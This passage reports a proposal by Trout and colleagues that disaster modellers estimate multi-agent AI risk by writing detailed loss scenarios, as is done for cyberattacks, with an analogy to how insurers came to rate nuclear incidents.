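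Trout and colleagues propose that disaster modellers estimate the multi-agent risk by writing detailed scenarios, as they already do for cyberattacks. For each scenario, the modellers would define an event, trace how the damage spreads and estimate the losses, including those expected only once in 100 or 250 years. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers were rating nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s despite very limited data, and credit this partly to engineers and site inspections. Modellers of AI risk would need similar access to find out how many agents depend on the same model and how often those agents interact, which Trout and colleagues say nobody tracks systematically.
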